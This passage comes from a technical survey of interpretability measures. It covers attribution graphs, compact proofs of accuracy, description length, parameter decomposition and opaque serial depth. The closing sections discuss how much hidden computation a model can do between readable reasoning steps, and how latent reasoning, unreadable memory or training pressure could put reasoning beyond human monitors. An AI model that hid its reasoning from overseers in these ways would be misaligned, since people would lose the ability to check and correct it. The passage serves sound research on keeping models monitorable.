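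In a separate test, Geng and colleagues made many altered versions of a circuit that completes a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Ranking these versions by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when activations were replaced with those from other prompts. When they were replaced with zeros, 53.4% of pairs were in the wrong order, which is no better than chance. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher was 25.5 points worse on average.

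Geng and colleagues suggest that circuits can be misranked because replacing the rest of the model also changes the inputs to the circuit. One circuit may score higher only because it performs better on the artificial inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's real signals on some of the replaced connections, without changing the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and the reversals held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

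The experiment shows that the artificial inputs can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not that they cause 96% of all misrankings. Geng and colleagues chose pairs that faithfulness consistently misranked, tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and counted a pair as a success if any one of them worked. They also measured Q with activations from other prompts, so their judgement of which circuit is better depends on artificial inputs too. Some disagreement between the two scores is natural, because a small change in probabilities can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

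### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

The circuits above describe a model's behaviour on a whole task. An attribution graph describes how a model arrives at one output for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that works roughly as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
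2. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, each token and each of these differences contributes directly to later features and to the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence, so that people can read what is left.

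For example, a model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output. Some of these paths also go through a feature that promotes "DAG".

The result of the first step alone is called the replacement model, because the transcoder replaces the MLPs. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

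Adding the transcoder's errors back makes the output match the model's exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence of a good explanation. The important measure is how much of the output depends on these errors, which appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, and nobody can say what it stands for.

### The replacement and completeness scores

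Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. First, they take the absolute value of every connection and scale each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths with one node in between, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

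The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output:

replacement = Σ (influence of token *k* on the output), summed over all tokens.

Everything else that reaches the output starts at an error node. The completeness score considers the inputs of each node separately:

completeness = Σ vₜ(1 − eₜ) / Σ vₜ,

where vₜ is node *t*'s influence on the output, eₜ is the share of its inputs that comes from error nodes, and the sums cover all nodes that have inputs. The output itself has an influence of 1. (This is different from Wang and colleagues' completeness, which compares a circuit and a model after both have lost the same heads.)

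Suppose a graph has four nodes: a token, a feature, an error node and the output. The feature receives 6 from the token and 2 from the error node, so its shares are 75% and 25%. The output receives 4 from the feature and −1 from the error node. Ignoring the minus sign, its shares are 80% and 20%. The influences on the output are then:

- **Feature:** 0.8
- **Token:** 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6
- **Error node:** 0.2 directly, plus 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 through the feature, for a total of 0.4

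The replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78. It is higher because it counts the explained part of each node's inputs, even if other inputs on the same path come from errors.

Errors reduce the replacement score more when paths are long. If 80% of every node's inputs come from other features or tokens, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are, but a three-step path has a replacement score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. Ameisen and colleagues' representative graph for a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, the same prompt gives a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

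The scores also depend on how one treats negative connections. Ameisen and colleagues mention that one can set them to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the four-node graph, this would leave the feature as the output's only input. The replacement score would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 and completeness from 0.78 to 0.88, although nobody had explained any more of the behaviour.

Both scores also fall when researchers simplify a graph, because the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in published case studies are often simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a maths problem". A full graph's score is therefore a poor guide to how much of the computation a reader can learn from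 the diagram.

Others use the same names for somewhat different scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that *Neuronpedia*, a website where people can build attribution graphs, counts only features that someone has grouped within a chosen part of the graph. This is closer to measuring what a person has examined, but it doesn't measure whether they have understood it correctly.

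### Whether the graph matches the model

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without working in the same way, so a graph could have no error nodes and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by switching features off in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured in the model, so connections that look strong in a graph are usually strong in the model too.

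Predictions were less reliable over more layers. Disturbing the model and its stand-in in the same way produced effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about single steps than about long chains of steps.

### What the graphs leave out

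In a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, but it is a useful check on the scores, because someone who saw only a completeness of 0.80 might expect the method to succeed much more often.

One reason for the difference is that the method freezes attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, at the values they had on the prompt. The graph therefore includes the information a head moved but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the head attended there because the word before it was also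 "Aunt".

The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B for the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text after "(B)", but left out the step of recognising that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless. It does not lower either score, because a frozen attention pattern is not an error node, so a graph could score 1.0 on both while leaving out the most important step.

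Errors can also be concentrated in the prompts that matter most for safety. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask the model for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. An average score over ordinary text would not reveal the problem.

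A graph of the active features also leaves out the features that stay inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and other features suppress them when a question mentions something familiar. If they are suppressed by mistake, the model may make up an answer. To see what was suppressed, researchers have to compare prompts in which the features are active with prompts in which they are not.

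### Improvements since 2025

The method has become much easier to use. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is free software that builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the original work. *ADAG* (2026) automates the slow work of describing a graph's parts, with results for models as large as Qwen3 32B.

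Researchers have also tried to deal with attention. Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kamath and colleagues that adds SAEs for attention or for the running total between layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make attention sparse, so that there are fewer connections to explain, and then builds attribution graphs.

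Using neurons as the circuit's nodes removes the reconstruction errors in the MLPs. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state a given city is in. They found small groups of neurons that represented the step from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them. Their tracing method still has the problem of holding attention patterns fixed.

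Attribution graphs originally treated every token separately, which makes them unwieldy for long conversations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead uses features that describe a whole turn, and tests them on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Features trained for this purpose scored better on completeness and replacement than ordinary features averaged over a turn afterwards, although they reconstructed single tokens slightly less accurately, with an error of 0.167 compared with 0.162.

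## How long an explanation has to be

A full list of a model's weights is enough to compute every output exactly, but it doesn't help people understand the model, so several measures count an explanation's length as well as its accuracy. These measures are based on the assumption that people who understand something can describe it more briefly. For example, reading out a million numbers takes days, but someone who notices that they are the first million even numbers can pass them on in one sentence.

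### Proofs as explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use mathematical proofs to test explanations. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. A lower bound of 95% guarantees that the model is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs.

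Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes the model's weights and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The second is an argument that this bound holds for any weights. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. They measure its tightness by dividing the lower bound by the true accuracy.

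Two kinds of proof require no understanding of the model. One shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is very short but useless. The other, the brute-force proof, runs the model on every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. This is feasible for the small transformers, since there are 64⁴ lists of four numbers, or about 16.8 million, but infeasible for a language model. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof than brute force without lowering the bound on accuracy much.

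*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together. The method also has an advantage over circuit faithfulness, which can exceed 100% when a circuit is wrong. A false explanation cannot push the method's bound above the true accuracy, because the general argument holds for any weights.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models on this task, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The models all work in much the same way. Each model's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

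The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the list (5, 9, 2, 7), for example, the largest number is 9, and the last number, 7, matters because the model produces its answer at that position. If the model is right on every list made from 9, 7 and just one of the other two numbers, such as (5, 9, 5, 7) and (2, 9, 2, 7), it must also be right on the original list. So the proof only needs to check lists with up to three different numbers, and it is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

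Sub-cubic proofs also use the way the models attend to larger numbers. They assume the worst case for all the small numbers at once instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

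The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The unexplained dimensions are the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. Across 102 ways of writing the proof, those that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length that simplified the attention head in the same way, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the simplification better.

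### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it does not examine. Suppose two parts of a model both depend on the largest number in the list. When that number is 20, they add 10 and 3 to the score of the right answer. When it is 40, they add 4 and 9. The total is 13 either way, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can only guarantee 4 + 3 = 7. The averaging trick in the table reduces this loss by moving the predictable part of one contribution into the other, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

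Errors with no known pattern are harder to deal with. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each raising or lowering the lead by 0.1. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically total about 1 point, so the model still gets the answer right. But a proof must allow for all 100 effects lowering the lead, which would reduce it by 10 points, so the proof cannot guarantee the answer.

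When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the combined error was small in practice, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that made the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a long proof doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have missed something important about how the model works.

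### Attempts on larger models

Proofs can help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which gave a proof three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account, which counts against both, though someone else might find a better way to turn them into proofs.

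People had to write these proofs by hand for each task, which limited the method to very small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a single set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The proof carries an error bound from one layer to the next:

new bound = K × old bound + new error,

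where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 1.5 after four layers and about 102 after ten.

The experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that affected the same neuron at the same time. Training the crosscoder to avoid this helped considerably. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance of a crosscoder trained this way, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

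*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) covers larger models, up to Gemma 2 2B, by proving something more limited. It sets an upper limit on how far an SAE or transcoder can be from the activations it is supposed to reproduce when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Existing tools cannot do this for a whole model at once, so the paper treats each layer separately. For GPT-2, the limits were much higher in later layers. Retraining one SAE with the proof in mind reduced its limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next token 21% of the time.

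### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that errors are unrelated unless someone has found a pattern in them. In the example of the 100 small effects, this would give an estimated total of about 1 instead of a worst case of 10. The estimate can be revised if someone later finds a pattern. When ARC applied this approach to a model that finds the largest number, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

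ARC researchers have since tested the approach on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat the usual method of averaging over random inputs, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The approach assumes that errors are unrelated, which suits random weights, but training creates patterns that the estimate would have to account for. Unlike a proof, an estimate also cannot rule out a rare failure.

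### Counting length and errors in the same unit

Proofs have two scores, length and tightness, and it isn't obvious how to trade one against the other. Someone comparing the cubic and sub-cubic proofs has to decide whether 25 percentage points of guaranteed accuracy are worth 32 million operations. Description length avoids this by measuring everything in bits:

total cost = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

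Suppose a lender's model has answered yes or no to 1,000 applicants. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. Explanation A is a 20-bit rule that is wrong about 50 applicants. Identifying one applicant out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the corrections take about 500 bits and the total is about 520. Explanation B is a 200-bit rule that is wrong about 10 applicants, so its corrections take about 100 bits and the total is about 300. B is the better explanation because its total is lower, even though its rule is ten times as long.

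With only 100 applicants and the same error rates, identifying an applicant takes about 7 bits. The total is then 55 bits for A and 207 for B, so B is longer than the 100 bits needed to list the answers. A detailed explanation is shorter than a list only if it covers enough cases.

ARC's version of this is called surprise accounting. The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Explaining that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each TRUE is less surprising, and the total, including the explanation, falls to 107.25 bits.

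The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other half, so one of them must always be TRUE. Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves nothing to explain. Finding the pattern in the NOT gates is an essential step towards this explanation, but it only reduces the total from 107.25 to 107.17 bits. The large saving comes when someone also finds the pattern in the AND and OR gates. An essential discovery can therefore leave the measure almost unchanged.

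Minimizing description length can also conflict with sparsity, the usual goal for SAEs. Identifying one feature takes about 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,000 features and 20 bits in a dictionary of a million. An explanation that uses three features from the small dictionary therefore takes 30 bits, while one that uses two features from the large dictionary takes 40, even though it is sparser. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) reports that when the two goals conflict, choosing SAEs by description length gives more intuitive results. Its experiments used images of handwritten digits.

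### The shortest explanation that is accurate enough

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the same sum but treat its two parts differently. Researchers know a network's weights exactly, so they can set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit:

minimise L(explanation), provided that d(part, rebuilt part) ≤ ε for every part.

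Here L is length in bits, d measures how far each part of the model is from what someone could rebuild using only the explanation, and ε is the largest error the user will accept. In the lender example, a limit of 5% wrong answers would favour A, because both rules qualify and A is shorter. A limit of 2% would rule out A and leave B.

The limit applies to every part of the model, so an explanation has to describe how the model works as well as what it outputs. Any part can be truthfully described as "a mathematical function", but nobody could rebuild the part from that description.

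The length of an explanation that people can understand is hard to calculate, so Gauderis and colleagues use an upper limit on it. They add up the bits needed to describe how the model's parts connect, what each part computes, and what each part means to a person. A researcher can reduce the total by dividing the model differently, without changing what it does. Smaller parts are simpler to describe, but they need more connections. A computer can calculate the first two bit counts, while the third depends on who the explanation is for.

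### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea by splitting a network's weights into simple parts and using as few of them as possible for each input. Early versions worked only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more scalable, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied it to GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a new version, VPD, on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

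VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a subcomponent, which detects one pattern in the activation and writes one pattern to the output. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) is a single subcomponent. It adds the first input to twice the second, then multiplies the result by (1, 3). For the activation (4, 1), the sum is 6 and the output is (6, 18). Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights.

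A second network gives each subcomponent an importance, g, between 0 and 1 for every token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay fully on. If its importance is 0, researchers should be able to turn it down by any amount, or off completely, without changing the model's output. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

1. the change in the output when an adversary, a search for the most damaging combination, turns down unimportant subcomponents;
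2. the change in the output when they are turned down at random;
3. the total importance of all subcomponents on each token;
4. a charge for subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which encourages VPD to split up those with several jobs;
5. the size of Δ.

The adversary guards against a kind of cheating. Someone could invent a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component would reproduce the model's output on its own text and be unimportant on all the others. Each text would then need only one component and the output would be perfect, but the components would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The adversary prevents this by leaving some of the supposedly unimportant components on, which ruins the output.

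### Results for a small language model

VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, were important for any one token. Raising the limit on subcomponents hardly changed how many VPD used, while transcoders used more features whenever their limit was raised. This suggests that VPD's count depends more on the model than on the researchers' settings.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents on and Δ removed, the loss was 2.72. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached those losses after only 8–12% of its training. For the GPT-4 SAE, the figure was about 10%, and that SAE replaced the activations at only one point in the model. The two models are too different for a close comparison.

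The adversary could also find combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents that matter a great deal. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition has to withstand every possible attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that are barely in use. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough.

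They also edited the model by hand, changing one subcomponent involved in emoticons to make the model write "o" after the first character, as in ":o". This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did it with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a behaviour that seemed especially suitable for editing by hand.

In a forum post that shares the title of their paper, *Interpreting language model parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but acknowledge that it would struggle to separate many circuits that are all active on every token. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable version that works from the activations entering each weight matrix. The 67-million-weight model is tiny by current standards, so we don't yet know whether the number of important subcomponents stays manageable in a large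 one.

### Whether shorter is easier to understand

All these measures assume that a shorter explanation is easier to understand, which is not always true. A zip file of a book is shorter than the book, but nobody can read it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could similarly shorten the description of a neural network by replacing parts that correspond to familiar concepts with parts that do not. With superposition, for example, a list of neurons is shorter than a list of the concepts they store, but each neuron stands for a confusing mixture of concepts.

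They argue that a shorter description is better only if it saves more bits than it adds to explaining the parts to a person. If a new way of dividing up the model saves 300 bits but makes the parts 500 bits harder to explain, the explanation gets worse. They also suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure people find easy, such as parts with few connections. They prove that, with such a code, shortening the description always improves the explanation. They expect this to work in practice because the patterns a model uses to solve a task are often the ones people use too. If a model has no such patterns, the search for a shorter description should fail, which would be informative.

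The proof's value depends on the choice of code. If researchers are wrong about what people find easy, the search could succeed and still produce something that nobody understands. Testing this would require experiments with people, such as forward simulation experiments that compare explanations of different lengths.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model helped them write shorter proofs, but they measured understanding by counting unexplained dimensions and did not test people. They also say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activated the same subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. It did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with the features of ordinary transcoders, so VPD's explanation was not noticeably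 easier to interpret in this test, even though it preserved more of the explained model's performance with the same number of active parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that VPD may be minimising the wrong quantity. It minimises the number of weights in use, but people want a short account of the computation, including how the parts interact. Two simple subcomponents can still combine in a complicated way when their outputs feed into the same neuron. There is no general measure of how simple such a computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard finding one as an open problem.

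## How much reasoning can happen between readable steps

When a language model writes out its reasoning, people can read part of its computation without a dictionary of features. How much this helps depends on what the model can work out between one written token and the next. Opaque serial depth measures this by counting computational steps. Unlike the scores in earlier sections, it doesn't require anyone to explain an activation. Researchers can calculate it from the model's design before training begins.

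### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Information in a transformer moves through the layers in one direction. Layer 20's output can reach layer 21, for the same token or a later one, but it can't go back to layer 5. It can return to the earlier layers only as text, when the first layer reads the new token at the start of the next pass. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down some of its intermediate results.

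Only steps that depend on each other count towards this limit. A computer with enough processors can multiply 1,000 pairs of numbers all at once. But extra processors don't help it put a number through a scrambling formula 1,000 times, using each result as the next input, because a good formula has no known shortcut. Transformers are very good at work that can be done in parallel, like the multiplications, but limited at work that must be done in sequence, like the repeated scrambling.

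*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) turns this argument into a measure. It cites results from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit that is both shallow and reasonably small can solve certain problems, including planning a series of actions with uncertain effects. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning without writing any of it down.

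### Counting steps in a circuit

The obvious measure is the number of layers, but it isn't clear what a layer is. Many models rescale their activations between the main blocks, for example, and one engineer might count that as a separate layer while another does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the whole network as a circuit of very simple operations, or gates. (These circuits describe the entire calculation, unlike the circuits that researchers extract to explain a single behaviour.) A gate may do one of two things:

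- combine two numbers by adding them, multiplying them, or taking the larger or smaller one;
- apply a function to a single number, such as turning anything negative into zero.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest route from an input to an output. Gates that work in parallel don't add to it. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, the number of times n must be halved to reach 1, rounded up.

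Many different circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest one:

depth(f) = min over allowed circuits C of [max over routes P through C of length(P)].

The word "allowed" refers to a limit on size. Without that limit, someone could replace any network with a huge lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input. The table would be fairly shallow however long the original calculation was, so the measure would miss the reasoning it is supposed to detect. A table for just 300 yes-or-no inputs would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the number of gates to be at most polynomial in the number of weights, so it may grow like the square or cube of that number, for example, but not exponentially.

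The last step is to mark the points in the circuit that people can read, always including the model's inputs and outputs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest route that doesn't pass through a readable point. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole computation is a chain of 1,000 passes through the network. But if those tokens are readable, every opaque route ends at the next token, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

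Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers take the network as its developers wrote it, split every large sum into a tree of pairwise additions, and count the gates along the longest path. This count is an upper bound on the minimum depth, because a shallower circuit might exist.

### A small network worked by hand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The longest route through it has three parts:

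- **First hidden layer:** each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and turns negative results into zero (1 step), for a total of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and turns negative results into zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
- **Output:** the network multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), for a total of 3.

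The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers from four units to eight would increase the number of weights from 24 to 80 but the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums would take one more step. Keeping four units per layer and adding a third hidden layer would add only 16 weights but increase the depth to 13. Depth therefore depends much more on the number of layers than on their width.

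Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand bounds on how much reasoning Google's Gemma 3 models can do between readable steps when each model reads the longest text it can accept. They also wrote a free program that calculates a bound from a model's code.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
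| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 steps.

The program takes a few seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours. However, its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses shortcuts. For example, it may count adding a constant to a large sum as a separate step, when the constant could usually be included in the sum at no extra depth.

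### How the design changes the depth

The formula for growth is more informative than any single bound because it shows what would happen if developers scaled up a different design. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width of the activations, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
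| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in activations | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable long-term memory | no limit in terms of L, D and T |

A recurrent network passes an activation from each token to the next, so an opaque route can run along the text as well as up through the layers. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, the route can include up to 10,060 moves instead of 60.

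In latent reasoning, a model reasons in activations instead of words. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's last activation back into its first layer without first turning it into a token, so each reasoning step adds the depth of another full pass between readable steps. An unreadable long-term memory could extend this reasoning further, because a model could retrieve a stored activation, work on it and store the result for a later conversation.

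Some designs look more serial than they are. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually carries a hidden state from token to token. But Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that a mathematically equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel. For example, adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding pairs in parallel takes 10. Because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, Mamba's is only moderately higher than a similar transformer's.

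### What counts as readable

The formulas for latent reasoning assume that nobody can read the activations. If people could read them, the opaque serial depth would again be that of a single pass. For a model that takes 1,000 latent reasoning steps, changing this assumption changes the result by a factor of 1,000, far more than any improvement in the circuit would.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition of readability exists. One of the two ways they suggest to judge it is to test whether people, or AI models standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from what they read. Researchers set up cases where they already know the answer, such as whether the prompt contained a hint, and check whether a reader can tell.

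The other way is to look at how training shaped the intermediate step. Language models learn to imitate human writing, so they should use words in roughly the way people do. This argument is weaker if training also rewards something else. For instance, training a model to solve hard problems rewards any reasoning text that leads to the right answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think current reasoning models are probably still readable, but much more of this training could make them less so.

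A reader can also understand an intermediate result without understanding how the model reached it. If a model's draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model's best guess has changed, but not why. A chain of thought often gives the reasons too, since it imitates the way people explain things. Opaque serial depth doesn't distinguish between intermediate results that come with reasons and those that don't.

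### A rule that works before training

Companies deciding what to build can't use a test that only works on a finished model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a stricter rule in September 2026, and the paper by Sheffield and colleagues is its newest version. The rule treats an intermediate step as readable if it has its roots in natural language, which requires three things:

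- **A start in human material.** The model first learned to produce these outputs by imitating things people can understand, such as text, computer code or images.
- **No new kinds of output.** The model can't use invented tokens, averages of several tokens or raw activations.
- **No change in what the outputs are for.** Developers haven't altered the model so that it treats its text as a code for some other kind of data.

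Training therefore can't adjust the tokens by tiny amounts to suit the next pass, as it does with activations inside the network. Such adjustments wouldn't correspond to any change in meaning that a person would recognise.

The last condition excludes systems that only appear to reason in words. A developer could build a model that reasons in activations and use a natural language autoencoder to turn each activation into text and back between steps. The autoencoder's training would reward text for preserving the information in the activation, and the Carthage experiments showed that text can do this even when most of its statements are false. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count such a system as reasoning in activations.

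Redwood Research's rule (Sheffield and colleagues) and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' criteria disagree about some important cases. Several methods feed the model a weighted average of likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this readable, since the averages consist of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such averages when it learned from human text. They also disagree about reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training, which would fail a test based on answering questions but remains readable under Redwood Research's rule.

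Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count garbled text as readable because nobody can predict before training whether a model's reasoning will stay clear. A rule that required clear text would also encourage companies to train the reasoning to look tidy, which could make it a less accurate record of what the model is doing. The drawback is that a company can satisfy their rule with a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

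### An approximate formula

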